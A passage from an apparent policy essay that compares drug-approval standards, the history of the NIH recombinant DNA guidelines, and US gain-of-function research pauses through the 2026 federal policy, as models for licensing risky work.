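The stricter standard works very well if the company remains as willing to keep testing. It keeps out three-quarters of the bad drugs that would have passed and loses very few good ones, though testing takes about twice as long. But longer testing costs more, and a company that expects it may give up after the first unfavorable result. Nearly half of the good drugs would then be abandoned, and the FDA's records would not show them as refusals because the company would never have applied.

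The share of applications that the FDA approves understates how strict the system is. The FDA approves most of the applications that companies complete, but only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials wins approval. Most of the rest fail in testing or their makers drop them.

How strict the standard should be depends on the disease. Regulators conventionally want a trial result that a useless drug would produce by luck no more than 2.5% of the time. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) uses data on the death and disability each disease causes to calculate the limit that would minimize the total expected harm from approving bad drugs and refusing good ones. The best limit was around 25% for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and has few treatments, and a little over 1% for prostate cancer, which is stricter than the usual limit.

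A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a useful drug at the 2.5% limit would have about a 98% chance at a 25% limit, but a useless drug would pass one time in four instead of one in forty. For someone with pancreatic cancer, that is probably a good trade. The comparison is again between $pH$ and $(1-p)B$, and $B$ is large because refusing a drug that works does the patient so much harm. The exact figures depend on how one values side effects against lost years of life, but it seems hard to dispute that a single standard for every disease is wrong.

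In practice, the FDA has never applied this standard entirely uniformly. It traditionally read "substantial evidence" as requiring two successful trials. A useless drug would pass both only once in 1,600 attempts, but a useful drug with an 80% chance of passing each trial would pass both only 64% of the time. Federal law now also lets the agency accept one good trial with confirmatory evidence, and in early 2026 the FDA's leaders announced that this would become the default. In late 2025, they had proposed approving some individually tailored treatments for very rare diseases after success in just a few patients, if the treatment acted on a known biological cause.

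Under these changes, the company must still prove its case before it can sell the drug, but the burden of proof is lighter. Whether that is wise depends largely on the strength of the confirmatory evidence. Little is lost if that evidence is strong, but if reviewers accept almost anything as confirmation, a useless drug's chance of approval rises toward one in forty.

Accelerated approval goes further by letting companies supply some of the proof after sales begin. Since 1992 the FDA has approved some drugs for serious diseases on an early sign of benefit, on condition that the company later confirms that patients actually do better. In 2011 it used this process to approve Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth. A large follow-up trial published in 2019 found no benefit, but the company contested withdrawal and the drug stayed on the market until 2023. A 2022 law lets the FDA require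 the follow-up trial to be under way before it grants approval, which should help more with slow trials than with long disputes over their results.

### Harm that spreads beyond the patient

Drug law supports the case for licensing on the question of who must act. A company can start the approval process itself, knows roughly what it must prove, and is entitled to an answer. But the thalidomide case shows why a license for something more dangerous than a drug should not take effect automatically when officials are too busy or forget to act.

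The rules for research are a less reliable model. The FDA can let a trial begin without explicit approval because the number of people at risk is roughly the number who take the drug. Thalidomide was a partial exception, because its worst effects fell on children, who had not consented. Still, the number of children harmed was limited by the number of pregnant women who took it, and no new cases appeared once women stopped taking it.

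Stopping a drug trial does not stop an infection that has already spread outside it. If one participant caught a new virus, and each infected person gave it to two others, 2,047 people would have been infected after ten rounds, however small the trial was. Carpenter and Ezell list risks that can spread as one reason drug-style approval may suit frontier AI poorly. They also note that infectious disease specialists know at least some of the warning signs to look for in biological medicines, which helps more with familiar germs than with new ones.

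The studies of deadlines and standards have the same limitation. They count withdrawals, warnings and patients' lost years of life, which are adequate measures only if someone is left to notice the mistake and correct it. Nine additional drugs with severe problems in thirteen years may be tolerable in exchange for faster approval if the FDA can relabel or withdraw them. Faster approval would be much harder to accept if one mistake could start an epidemic, and allowing the first experiment would then need at least as much proof as allowing sales.

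## How the recombinant DNA ban became a review system

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from two organisms, often of different species. They then put it into a living cell, usually a bacterium, which copies it each time it divides.

Researchers first reported the recombinant DNA technique in 1972. Over the next ten years, American rules on it changed from a voluntary halt to a ban on a few kinds of experiment, and then to case-by-case review of those experiments and no central review of most others. This is a strong example of a ban turning into a licensing system, but the change took longer than necessary, and for one of the banned experiments it came before anyone had gathered much evidence of safety.

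### From a halt to a rulebook

In July 1974 eleven scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), asking scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The usual host was *Escherichia coli*, which also lives in the human gut and exchanges genes with other bacteria, so a dangerous gene might spread. The scientists acknowledged that this risk was "potential rather than demonstrated".

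The halt would last until scientists had either evaluated the hazards better or developed adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. They could therefore end it without knowing how large the risk was, as long as they could contain the molecules. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the halt, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

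Seven months later, about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference center in California to decide whether to continue the ban. They had learned little about the hazards. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) wrote in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that evaluating them had "proved to be extremely difficult". The participants relied instead on containment, which included breeding bacteria and viruses that would barely survive outside a laboratory. They agreed that most work should go ahead with precautions that matched its estimated risk. The precautions would start strict and relax as knowledge improved.

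Many of the weakened strains did not exist yet, so the decision to end the halt relied partly on the expectation that scientists would develop them. The statement reduced the danger by telling scientists to wait for these strains before doing some of the riskier work. It also listed a few experiments that nobody should attempt yet, including work with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, replaced this advice with stricter guidelines in June 1976. Its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, known as the RAC, had drafted them. Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, lists six kinds of experiment that they prohibited:

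- using DNA from dangerous pathogens, such as the smallpox virus, or from certain cancer-causing viruses
- making organisms that carry genes for potent toxins, such as botulinum toxin or snake venom
- making plant diseases more virulent or able to infect more species
- deliberately releasing any organism with recombinant DNA into the environment
- giving microbes resistance to a drug that they do not naturally acquire, if that could make the drug less useful
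- growing more than 10 liters of organisms known to make harmful products, unless the RAC made an exception

The best laboratories could probably have contained most of these organisms. NIH banned the experiments anyway, because the damage would be so great if containment failed.

All other experiments needed a level of physical containment, from P1 to P4, and a level of biological containment, from EK1 to EK3.

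| Level | What it required |
|---|---|
| P1 | Ordinary good practice, as in a hospital microbiology laboratory |
| P2 | Safety cabinets for certain operations |
| P3 | A whole laboratory with air flowing inward |
| P4 | An isolated facility with airtight cabinets and built-in gloves |
| EK1 | K-12, a harmless laboratory strain of *E. coli* |
| EK2 | A weakened version, with at most about one in 100 million surviving outside the laboratory |
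| EK3 | The same, confirmed by tests in animals |

A scientist inserting random fragments of bird DNA into *E. coli* needed P3 and EK2. If the scientist first purified the fragment and showed that it contained no harmful genes, either level could drop by one. Random fragments of primate DNA, which might contain viruses able to infect people, required either P3 with EK3 or P4 with EK2. By January 1977 nobody had submitted an EK3 strain for certification, and there were few P4 laboratories. The guidelines allowed these experiments, but they were effectively prohibited for scientists who couldn't get into a P4 laboratory.

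Britain drew up its own guidelines the same year and prohibited nothing outright. Singer thought the two sets of rules were similar overall. A country could therefore set up a review system without starting from a ban.

### How the prohibitions loosened

Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director who issued the guidelines, thought they needed revising within six months. But they contained no procedure for making changes, and they stayed almost unchanged for thirty months. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Fredrickson blames the delay partly on disputes about due process. NIH had to deal with public hearings, environmental reviews and two lawsuits while Congress considered bills to replace the guidelines.

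The December 1978 revision lowered the containment levels for most experiments and exempted the safest ones. It also let anyone propose a change. NIH would publish the proposal at least thirty days before a RAC meeting, the committee would debate it in public and vote, and the director would decide. Talbot reports in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* that the rules then changed about every three months.

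The new procedure made the main difference in 1979, since scientific knowledge did not suddenly start growing ten times as fast that year. People now had a way to ask for a change and a committee that had to discuss it. A ban is much more likely to turn into a licensing system if the law provides for both from the start.

The revision also let the director grant exceptions to the prohibitions, on the RAC's advice. The table shows what happened to the most common kind of work and to one of the banned experiments.

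| Date | Ordinary work with *E. coli* K-12 | Deliberate release of altered organisms |
|---|---|---|
| July 1976 | Allowed at set levels of containment | Prohibited |
| December 1978 | Allowed, mostly at lower levels | Prohibited unless the director grants an exception |
| January 1980 | Lower levels again, and many scientists need notify only a local committee | No change |
| Summer 1981 | Exempt from the guidelines | The director approves the first release |
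| April 1982 | Exempt | Allowed with the director's permission |
| June 1983 | Exempt | A separate procedure for certain plants |

*The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) reports that about 80% of all recombinant DNA studies used K-12, so the 1981 exemption removed most of the field from central control.

In April 1981 David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, and Allan Campbell proposed turning the guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee published a version of the proposal that also replaced the prohibitions with warnings. Susan Gottesman, who chaired a group reviewing the guidelines, offered an alternative that kept them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding and required review before certain experiments. In February 1982 the committee voted 17 to 3 for Gottesman's plan.

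That vote fits poorly with the theory that bans naturally become licenses. This ban could easily have become only advice. It became a review system because the committee, made up mostly of scientists, decided to keep one.

The review system lasted for decades. Under NIH's *Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1994), requirements still ranged from RAC review and NIH approval to exemption. Tennessee Tech's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2014) lists the transfer of drug resistance, which NIH had banned in 1976, among the experiments that needed approval from both NIH and a local committee.

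### Releasing organisms into the environment

Two court rulings describe in detail how NIH went from banning deliberate releases to permitting them. In 1976, Fredrickson said that such releases were not yet feasible and that NIH could reconsider the ban if that changed. He stressed that it would then be most important to consider their environmental effects.

Two years later, NIH gave its director the power to make exceptions. Judge Sirica (1984), in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler*, found that the only stated reason was to allow experiments with a compelling purpose, such as measuring the risks. This was sensible because it avoided the problem Dean Ball raised, that a ban can block the research needed to lift it.

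But the director refused to limit exceptions to research on risk. He also rejected a proposed requirement for a clear benefit to society. He asked the RAC to consider more definite standards, but none ever appeared. Sirica concluded that a proposal only had to persuade the committee, preferably most of its members, and then the director.

NIH approved three releases. Stanford scientists wanted to test corn and Cornell scientists wanted to test tomato and tobacco plants, but practical problems stopped both projects. Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos at Berkeley proposed the third release to protect crops from frost. Certain bacteria on leaves help ice form, and the two scientists had altered some of these bacteria so that they no longer did. They hoped the altered bacteria would displace the natural ones.

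At the RAC's meeting in October 1982, members asked about the number of sites, missing information and possible effects on rainfall. They voted seven to five in favor of the proposal, with two abstentions, and the director postponed a decision. Lindow and Panopoulos then reduced the number of sites from six to one, a compromise that a class-wide ban would not have allowed, and the committee backed the revised proposal 19 to 0.

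Environmental groups sued before the test could begin. Judge Sirica halted the experiment and barred NIH from approving any other release. He found no sign that NIH had looked in 1978 for data on the hazards of experiments it had banned outright two years earlier. On appeal, Judge Wright (1985), in *Foundation on Economic Trends, et al. v. Margaret M. Heckler*, upheld the order against the Berkeley test but lifted the one against other releases. Wright noted that the RAC's record covered the spread of the bacteria in one sentence, taken almost word for word from the scientists' proposal.

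Neither judge found the experiment dangerous. Sirica said he was not competent to judge the science, and bacteria with the same trait already occurred in nature. Still, the rulings show that NIH had replaced a ban with permission without first examining the reason for the ban. The Berkeley scientists finally treated their potatoes in 1987, after the Environmental Protection Agency gave them a permit.

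A small change in 1982 strongly supports the equivalence view. NIH stopped calling the director's decisions "exceptions" to a prohibition and started calling them "permission". Wright considered the revision largely semantic. Before and after it, a scientist needed the same approval from the same official and had no right to it. In the German terms described earlier, both versions were repressive bans with a reservation of exemption.

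### Why the rules loosened

The best evidence concerned *E. coli* K-12. In June 1977 NIH brought experts on bacteria and infection to a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts. Talbot reports that they agreed K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. Fredrickson later regretted that the molecular biologists who wrote the guidelines had not consulted such experts earlier.

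Scientists had also bred the weakened bacteria promised at Asilomar. NIH certified the strain x1776 by January 1977. Researchers could make such strains sensitive to sunlight and to bile acids in the gut, and dependent on nutrients that are scarce in nature.

Natural competitors would probably outgrow even ordinary bacteria in the wild if those bacteria carried foreign DNA, because copying and using it takes energy. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) gives an example in which altered bacteria make up 90% of a population but grow 10% more slowly than their natural competitors. Their share falls to one in a million after 207 generations, or about eight days if a generation takes an hour.

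By the same argument, a gene that made bacteria grow 10% faster could take them from one in a million to 90% of a population about as quickly. NIH acknowledged that antibiotic resistance could help bacteria survive in this way, so the calculation was reassuring about most foreign genes but not about resistance, which was one of the things the guidelines banned.

The best-known direct test used polyoma, a virus that infects mice and can cause tumors in newborn laboratory animals but does not appear to infect people. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH led a team that put the virus's DNA into weakened *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice by mouth and by injection. No mouse caught the virus from the bacteria. Some forms of the recombinant DNA did infect mice when the team injected the DNA itself, but far less readily than the virus did.

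Opponents had sued to block this study, and a court ruled for the government in March 1978. The team published its results early in 1979, just after the revised guidelines took effect. The polyoma tests can therefore explain the later exemptions better than they explain the 1978 revision. They also covered only one virus in one kind of bacterium, so they could not show that every combination was safe.

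Meanwhile, nothing went wrong. By 1983 scientists in thousands of laboratories had made millions of clones, meaning populations of cells that carry the same inserted DNA, and nobody had demonstrated an actual hazard. Suppose that they had made three million, and that each had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a noticeable accident. The chance of seeing no accidents would be

$$(1-10^{-6})^{3{,}000{,}000} \approx 5\%.$$

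The true risk per clone was therefore probably below one in a million, assuming that someone would have noticed an accident and that the clones were a fair sample. They were a fair sample of ordinary work with K-12, which made up most of the research, but scientists could learn almost nothing from them about the prohibited experiments, which hardly anyone had done.

### Critics of the process

Some critics doubt that evidence was the main reason for the change. Sheldon Krimsky, a professor of urban policy who served on the RAC, argued that scientists' interests mattered too, and that scientists had defined the problem narrowly as one of laboratory safety. Weapons, commercial use and the genetic engineering of people got much less attention.

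The official record partly supports Krimsky. The RAC's first fourteen members were all scientists, and NIH both funded and regulated the research. Fredrickson wrote that guidelines would protect scientists' opportunity to continue their experiments, since some communities were threatening to regulate or prohibit the work themselves. In June 1982 the committee also decided not to forbid the use of recombinant DNA to develop biological weapons, but it had a good reason, since the Biological Weapons Convention already covered such weapons.

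Critics also thought the question addressed at the Falmouth meeting was too narrow, because K-12 might pass its foreign DNA to hardier bacteria in the gut even if it could not start an epidemic itself. Singer thought this was unlikely with the bacteria and carrier DNA the guidelines specified, but acknowledged that some of the relevant information was missing.

The committee's membership probably influenced the result. Bringing in experts on infection led to looser rules for K-12, and adding more ecologists might well have led to stricter rules for releases. A 1984 House subcommittee report criticized the RAC's limited expertise on environmental hazards and recommended stopping approvals until a panel from several agencies could review each release.

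Krimsky's criticism is therefore much stronger for releases than for K-12. Scientists had an interest in looser rules for both, but they had good evidence only for K-12. That interest may explain why they pressed for change, but it doesn't weaken the evidence.

### Who had to obey

The guidelines were conditions on grants, so a scientist who broke them risked losing NIH money. At first they covered only research that NIH conducted or supported. After 1978 they covered all recombinant DNA experiments at any institution that received NIH funds for such work, and other federal agencies adopted the same rules for their own grants. A company with no federal money could legally do any of the six prohibited experiments.

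Most companies complied anyway. By 1983, 51 of them had registered their safety committees with NIH, according to Talbot. Some asked for approval to exceed the 10-liter limit so they could make insulin, growth hormone and interferon, although no law required them to ask. They may have wanted to reassure the public and discourage Congress from passing stricter rules.

In 1977, Congress considered more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA research. Johnson describes proposals ranging from a conditional ban, in the form of a total moratorium until the risks had been assessed, to licenses for researchers and laboratories. Scientists and their organizations lobbied hard against the bills, some of which included heavy penalties. Two major bills got through committee, but no bill reached the floor of either house.

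Some local governments acted sooner. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month halt to P3 and P4 research at Harvard and MIT. It appointed a review board that included a nurse, an engineer, a social worker and a former mayor who owned a heating-oil business. None of the members knew anything about recombinant DNA at first. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended in January 1977 that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with a few additional restrictions. The council agreed the next month, and the city later began to require permits.

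The Cambridge halt ended within about a year because the council had named a board, given it a question to answer and set a deadline. The board also gave the public a say, which the Asilomar meeting had not really done. The meeting's 150 participants included sixteen journalists and four lawyers, but nobody had chosen them to represent the people who lived near the laboratories.

### Gene therapy and the end of the committee's review

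As the RAC gave up control of routine laboratory work, it began to oversee human experiments. In 1984 it decided that the full committee must review any proposal to put recombinant DNA into a person. *Nature*'s news report *Watch on human experiments* (1984) attributes the decision largely to the closing of a presidential commission on bioethics the year before. The rule legally bound only recipients of federal research money, but industry agreed to follow it.

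Gene therapy differed from the earlier laboratory work because the FDA already had power over human trials. A scientist with NIH funding therefore needed clearance from both the RAC and the FDA. The RAC met in public and could discuss the ethics of a trial. The FDA usually worked in private, but its decisions legally bound everyone.

NIH (1995) moved toward combining the two reviews. The next year it proposed abolishing the RAC and received 71 comments (NIH, *Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee; Meeting*, 1997). NIH (1996) then offered a compromise that would cut the committee from 25 members to 15 and leave approval of individual trials to the FDA. Under the final changes, which NIH announced in October 1997, the committee could still discuss unusual trials in public but could no longer block them (NIH, *Recombinant DNA Research*, 1997).

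In 2018 NIH proposed ending that review as well, along with the requirement to register trials, because other rules already required the same information. NIH made the change in 2019, renamed the committee, and gave it a broader role advising on new biotechnologies. The FDA still controls gene therapy trials and sales, as it does for drugs.

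## The pauses on gain-of-function research and what followed them

In gain-of-function research, scientists alter a germ or toxin in ways that make it more harmful, more transmissible or able to infect new hosts. They hope to learn how dangerous viruses might evolve and to prepare vaccines and treatments, according to *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* from CIDRAP, a news service at the University of Minnesota. Critics fear that an altered virus could escape and start a pandemic, or that published results could help someone make a weapon.

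Scientists or the US government have halted some gain-of-function research three times since 2012, each time intending the halt to be temporary. They are a good test of the third disputed point, what ends a pause. The first two halts ended without any finding that the work was safe, and the third can end without one.

### Sixty days that became a year

In 2011 scientists announced that they had made a form of H5N1 bird flu that could pass between mammals. After a public outcry, leading flu researchers from several countries agreed in January 2012 to stop such work for 60 days while they explained its benefits and governments reviewed their rules. The researchers did not resume the work until January 2013, Yandell reported the following month in *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

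The 60-day limit had little force because the scientists had set it themselves and could extend it. It was also far too short for governments to write new rules. When the researchers ended the halt, they said that colleagues in the United States, or with American funding, should keep waiting until the US government had decided on its conditions. In February 2013 the government announced new policies for work on H5N1 and other pathogens and adopted a framework for deciding which H5N1 proposals to fund. American scientists had been waiting for a procedure, and nobody had to show that the experiments had become safer.

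### The 2014 pause and the policy that ended it

The government itself imposed the second halt in October 2014, when it paused funding for certain work with influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. By NIH's count, the pause initially stopped 21 projects. NIH later exempted ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS.

The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, to recommend a permanent policy. According to CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, the board commissioned a 1,000-page study of risks and benefits and a paper on ethics, and held two symposia at the National Academies. It finished its recommendations in June 2016. It mainly recommended that experts from several fields review certain proposals before the government funded them.

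The White House turned this into guidance for federal agencies on January 9, 2017, in the last days of the Obama administration. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH, could then end the pause by setting up a suitable review process. HHS said that adopting the recommendations "will satisfy the requirements for lifting the current research funding pause". HHS issued its review framework on December 19, 2017, and NIH lifted the pause the same day, as announced in its *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017).

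The pause therefore depended on the government adopting a new policy. A more alarming risk study might have led to a stricter review process, but the government did not have to find the research safe before allowing it to resume. The pause lasted 38 months. The board finished its work after about 20 months, and officials spent the other 18 turning its advice into a procedure.

It would have been very hard to make safety itself the condition, because experience says so little about rare accidents. Suppose that each project had a one-in-10,000 chance of starting a pandemic each year. If the 11 projects without exemptions had all run for three years, the chance of no pandemic would have been

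$$(1-10^{-4})^{33} \approx 99.7\%.$$

An accident-free record would therefore be almost as likely at that risk as at no risk. It would take about 30,000 accident-free project-years to be 95% confident that the annual risk was below one in 10,000. Scientists using recombinant DNA could point to millions of harmless clones, but nobody will run that many gain-of-function projects. A risk of one in 10,000 is also not negligible if the harm is a pandemic that kills millions.

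The alternative was to judge each project in advance, but the government ended the pause before anyone had tested the new process. Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins told CIDRAP that he would have liked to see first whether the process worked as intended. The government could easily have tested it on some of the paused projects. Instead, the NSABB was to examine the process after HHS had used it on those projects.

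### What reviewers looked for

The framework, called Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO), covered any pathogen that met its definition, not only the three kinds of virus in the 2014 pause. The definition was demanding, because a pathogen had to be likely both to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death. The framework applied to research that scientists could reasonably expect to create, transfer or use a pathogen enhanced to have both traits.

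An application first went through NIH's ordinary scientific review. NIH staff then decided whether it met the definition and, if it did, sent it to a panel at HHS. The panel applied eight criteria. For example, the benefits had to justify the risks, the laboratory had to be able to respond quickly to an accident, and the work had to be ethically justifiable.

Another criterion required that no safer method could answer the same question equally well. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, saw a loophole in it. If a scientist asks whether a particular natural strain could easily evolve to spread between mammals, only a dangerous experiment can answer with certainty. Lipsitch therefore expected such projects always to meet the criterion, though he thought the question was not very useful because every natural strain is different. Closing the loophole would require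 reviewers to judge whether the question was worth answering, which is much harder to write into a rule.

Inglesby had a different worry about the framework's scope, which exempted surveillance (the collection and sequencing of pathogens already circulating). He pointed out that a new strain is equally risky whatever the reason for making it. Michael Osterholm, who had served on the NSABB, thought scientists could do the work safely but that the government still had no good rules for publishing the results. Such rules matter because an agency can't recall a paper once it is published.

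### Caution or evasion

Only four projects ever went through the HHS review. *Research Reviews*, a page from ASPR, the HHS office for emergency preparedness, describes what happened to them.

| Project | Sent to the panel | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two influenza projects stopped by the 2014 pause | 2018 | Approved with changes; NIH released the money in 2019 |
| A network of influenza research centers | 2019 | The panel refused the enhanced-pathogen work as proposed; NIH funded the rest |
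| A project with no published details | 2024 | The panel refused the enhanced-pathogen work as proposed; NIH funded none of the project |

Critics see the small number as a sign of evasion. Britschgi (2025), in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*, writes that NIH funded experiments on SARS-like coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology during the 2014 pause, and that the HHS panel never examined them after 2017. Senior NIH officials have denied that this work met the definitions then in force. Britschgi also writes that the panel let almost all of the few projects it reviewed proceed unmodified. This conflicts with ASPR's account, in which the panel turned down the risky part of two projects and required changes to the other two.

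The number might instead reflect caution, since scientists who expected a long review with an uncertain result may have proposed something safer. Projects that were never proposed do not appear in the records. But the refusals and required changes show only that the panel was fairly strict with the projects it received, and are not evidence about the projects that NIH staff decided not to send.

The best evidence on that question comes from the board that designed the system. NSABB (2023) found the additional review "generally appropriate" but warned that the policy could overlook some research on enhanced pathogens with pandemic potential. It also wanted scientists and their institutions to do more to identify such research. On this account, the weak point was the decision about what to review, which NIH made for its own grants. An agency that wants to fund a project has some reason to read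 the policy's definition of such research narrowly.

The dispute is harder to settle because ASPR does not publish the proposals for work that NIH declined to fund, so outsiders can't tell which criteria those projects failed. For the two approved projects, the panel found that no safer method would answer the question equally well. That finding fits Lipsitch's prediction, but it would also be correct if no such method existed.

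### A new policy and a third halt

In May 2024 the White House released a replacement for P3CO that would send more studies to special review, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), which reproduces a *Science* report. The new policy combined the rules for enhanced pathogens with separate rules for research that could help someone make a biological weapon. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that Lipsitch gave it an A minus but regretted how little the government would tell the public about the risky projects. The policy still left funding agencies to decide which experiments needed the tougher review.

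Universities had a year to prepare for the new policy, which was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. On May 5, President Trump issued Executive Order 14292, which directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) reports that the order also called for immediately ending federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research" in certain foreign countries, and for suspending such research in the United States at least until the revised or replacement policy was complete.

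The 120-day deadline passed on September 2, 2025, without a policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had advised NIH on the drafts, told Britschgi there was no practical reason for the delay. He said officials had argued mostly about how much the public would see and whether parts of the government could bypass the process on national security grounds. The White House approved the policy on July 20, 2026, and released it on July 28, almost eleven months late.

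The suspension continued after OSTP missed the deadline. The delay harmed scientists whose work NIH had stopped, while the officials responsible faced no automatic penalty. If the suspension had lapsed after 120 days, OSTP would have had a much stronger reason to finish on time, but any dangerous projects would have restarted with no new rules in place.

NIH had trouble deciding what to suspend. In July 2025 it stopped funding for 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu. Some scientists objected that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. Even critics of gain-of-function research thought some of the suspended work on bacteria and fungi posed minimal risk. The list included almost no research on viruses, and Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist who has campaigned against gain-of-function research, accused NIH's virology staff of failing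 to report the dangerous projects they oversaw.

NIH's leaders also distrusted the staff's judgment. OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* reproduces an NIH statement that staff at the agency's infectious disease institute had identified projects that might be dangerous, then "inappropriately" decided which ones really were and shortened the list. NIH's principal deputy director ordered them to submit the full list. Putting every doubtful case on hold reduces false approvals, but only among reported cases. If Ebright was right about the missing virus projects, the suspension blocked fairly safe work and let riskier work continue.

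### A ban with a license at its edge

The policy that followed, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), divides the most worrying experiments into two categories. Research is *dangerous* if it "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a germ more harmful or more transmissible, helping it to resist medicines or immunity, and recreating one that has died out. They also cover mirror organisms, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules. The government will not fund any dangerous research.

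*Potential* dangerous research is work that "could potentially result" in one of the same outcomes, with the same possibility of serious harm. Scientists can still get federal money for it, but only after an independent body has reviewed the project to ensure it is not in the dangerous category.

A scientist who thinks a project might fall into either category must first analyze its risks and benefits with a committee at their institution. If a funding agency is interested, the scientist and the committee prepare a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risk, including any necessary changes to the experiment. The independent body then has 90 days, "to the extent practicable", to make a recommendation, and the agency decides whether to fund the project. If the body misses the deadline, no decision follows automatically and the project stays unfunded. If the project is funded, the committee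 checks at least once a year that the scientist is following the plan.

This process is very close to licensing, at least for anyone who needs federal money. The ban made it necessary, because any rule against dangerous experiments must have a way to handle experiments whose danger is uncertain.

But the new reviewers have a narrower task than the P3CO panel did.

| | P3CO | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
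| Pathogens covered | Those likely to spread widely and cause severe disease in people | Any that can harm people, animals, plants or certain materials |
| Who identifies the projects | Mainly NIH staff | The scientist, the institution and the funding agency, with possible random audits |
| Who reviews them | A panel within HHS | One independent body for all federal agencies |
| What the applicant must show | That the benefits justify the risks, among other things | That the work is outside the dangerous category |
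| Can dangerous work get federal money? | Yes, if it passes | No |

P3CO allowed a scientist to admit that an experiment was dangerous and argue that it was worth doing. The new policy requires the scientist to change the experiment until it is no longer dangerous, and it explicitly does not count a plan for carrying out dangerous work safely as a plan for reducing risk.

The difference may be smaller than it looks, because under a footnote to the definition, reviewers should weigh a project's possible contribution to vaccines and treatments against its possible harm. A panel that values the research could use the footnote to decide that a project is not dangerous. It would then be doing much the same balancing as the P3CO panel, but as part of classifying the project.

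Reviewers can interpret the policy's wording differently. Work has the "potential" for a bad outcome if experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", and it becomes dangerous when the risk is "substantial", but the policy gives no numbers for either. Suppose one reviewer takes "substantial" to mean a 5% chance and another takes it to mean 20%. The first would consider a project with a 10% chance off limits, while the second would consider it fundable. Lipsitch was referring to this kind of uncertainty when he said the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive", as quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

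ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* does more to address the weak point that NSABB identified. It requires the scientist, the institution and the funding agency each to confirm that the work is not in a prohibited category before it can proceed. The independent body may also randomly audit up to a quarter of the projects whose scientists have declared that no review is needed. If it audited a full quarter every year, a falsely declared project that was eligible each year would have about a 58% chance of being audited within three years. Anyone who deliberately makes a false declaration risks losing federal research money for up to five years.

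The same penalty can apply to someone who fails to recognize and report dangerous work that nobody had foreseen, so honest scientists may avoid whole areas of research. Huxiu reports that the immunologist Gigi Gronvall believes the policy is meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research. Even if it isn't, a vague definition with a heavy penalty is likely to have some chilling effect.

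These policies only partly support the theory that bans turn into licenses. The 2025 order suspended dangerous research, and the 2026 policy replaced part of that suspension with case-by-case review. But it also turned the temporary suspension of clearly dangerous research into a funding ban with no exit condition. OSTP must review the policy at least every four years and could relax it, but no experiment or safety measure would oblige it to.

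### Waiting for the guidance

The policy's release in July 2026 did not restart any of the suspended work. NIH's notice of June 2025 had suspended projects "at least until implementation of the new policy", as quoted by the University of Maine. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says the suspension will be lifted as soon as agencies have issued guidance and the review system exists. Reviewers can then begin to process the flagged projects.

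Under the policy, agencies had until October 18, 2026 (90 days from July 20) to create the independent body and until November 17 (120 days) to issue guidance to research institutions. Another passage gives agencies 180 days, or until mid-January 2027, to issue their own guidance, so officials could argue that they still have time. Universities also have 180 days to set up their committees, and their proposals in the potential category cannot go forward until their own procedures are ready.

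Neither step appears to have been completed on time. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes for its researchers, still had the policy on its watchlist on November 24 and showed no NIH guidance on it, though it included other NIH notices from as late as November 16. In early December, NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) still described the guidance as forthcoming. ASPR had announced that a federally funded research center would run the independent body, but promised further details "at a later date".

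By then, the 40 projects had been on hold for well over a year. A scientist studying tuberculosis could not end the wait, however good the evidence that the work was safe, because only officials could meet the remaining conditions. Under a working licensing system, that scientist could at least apply for permission. The 2014 pause had the same flaw, though some scientists could get exemptions.

### Costs and limits

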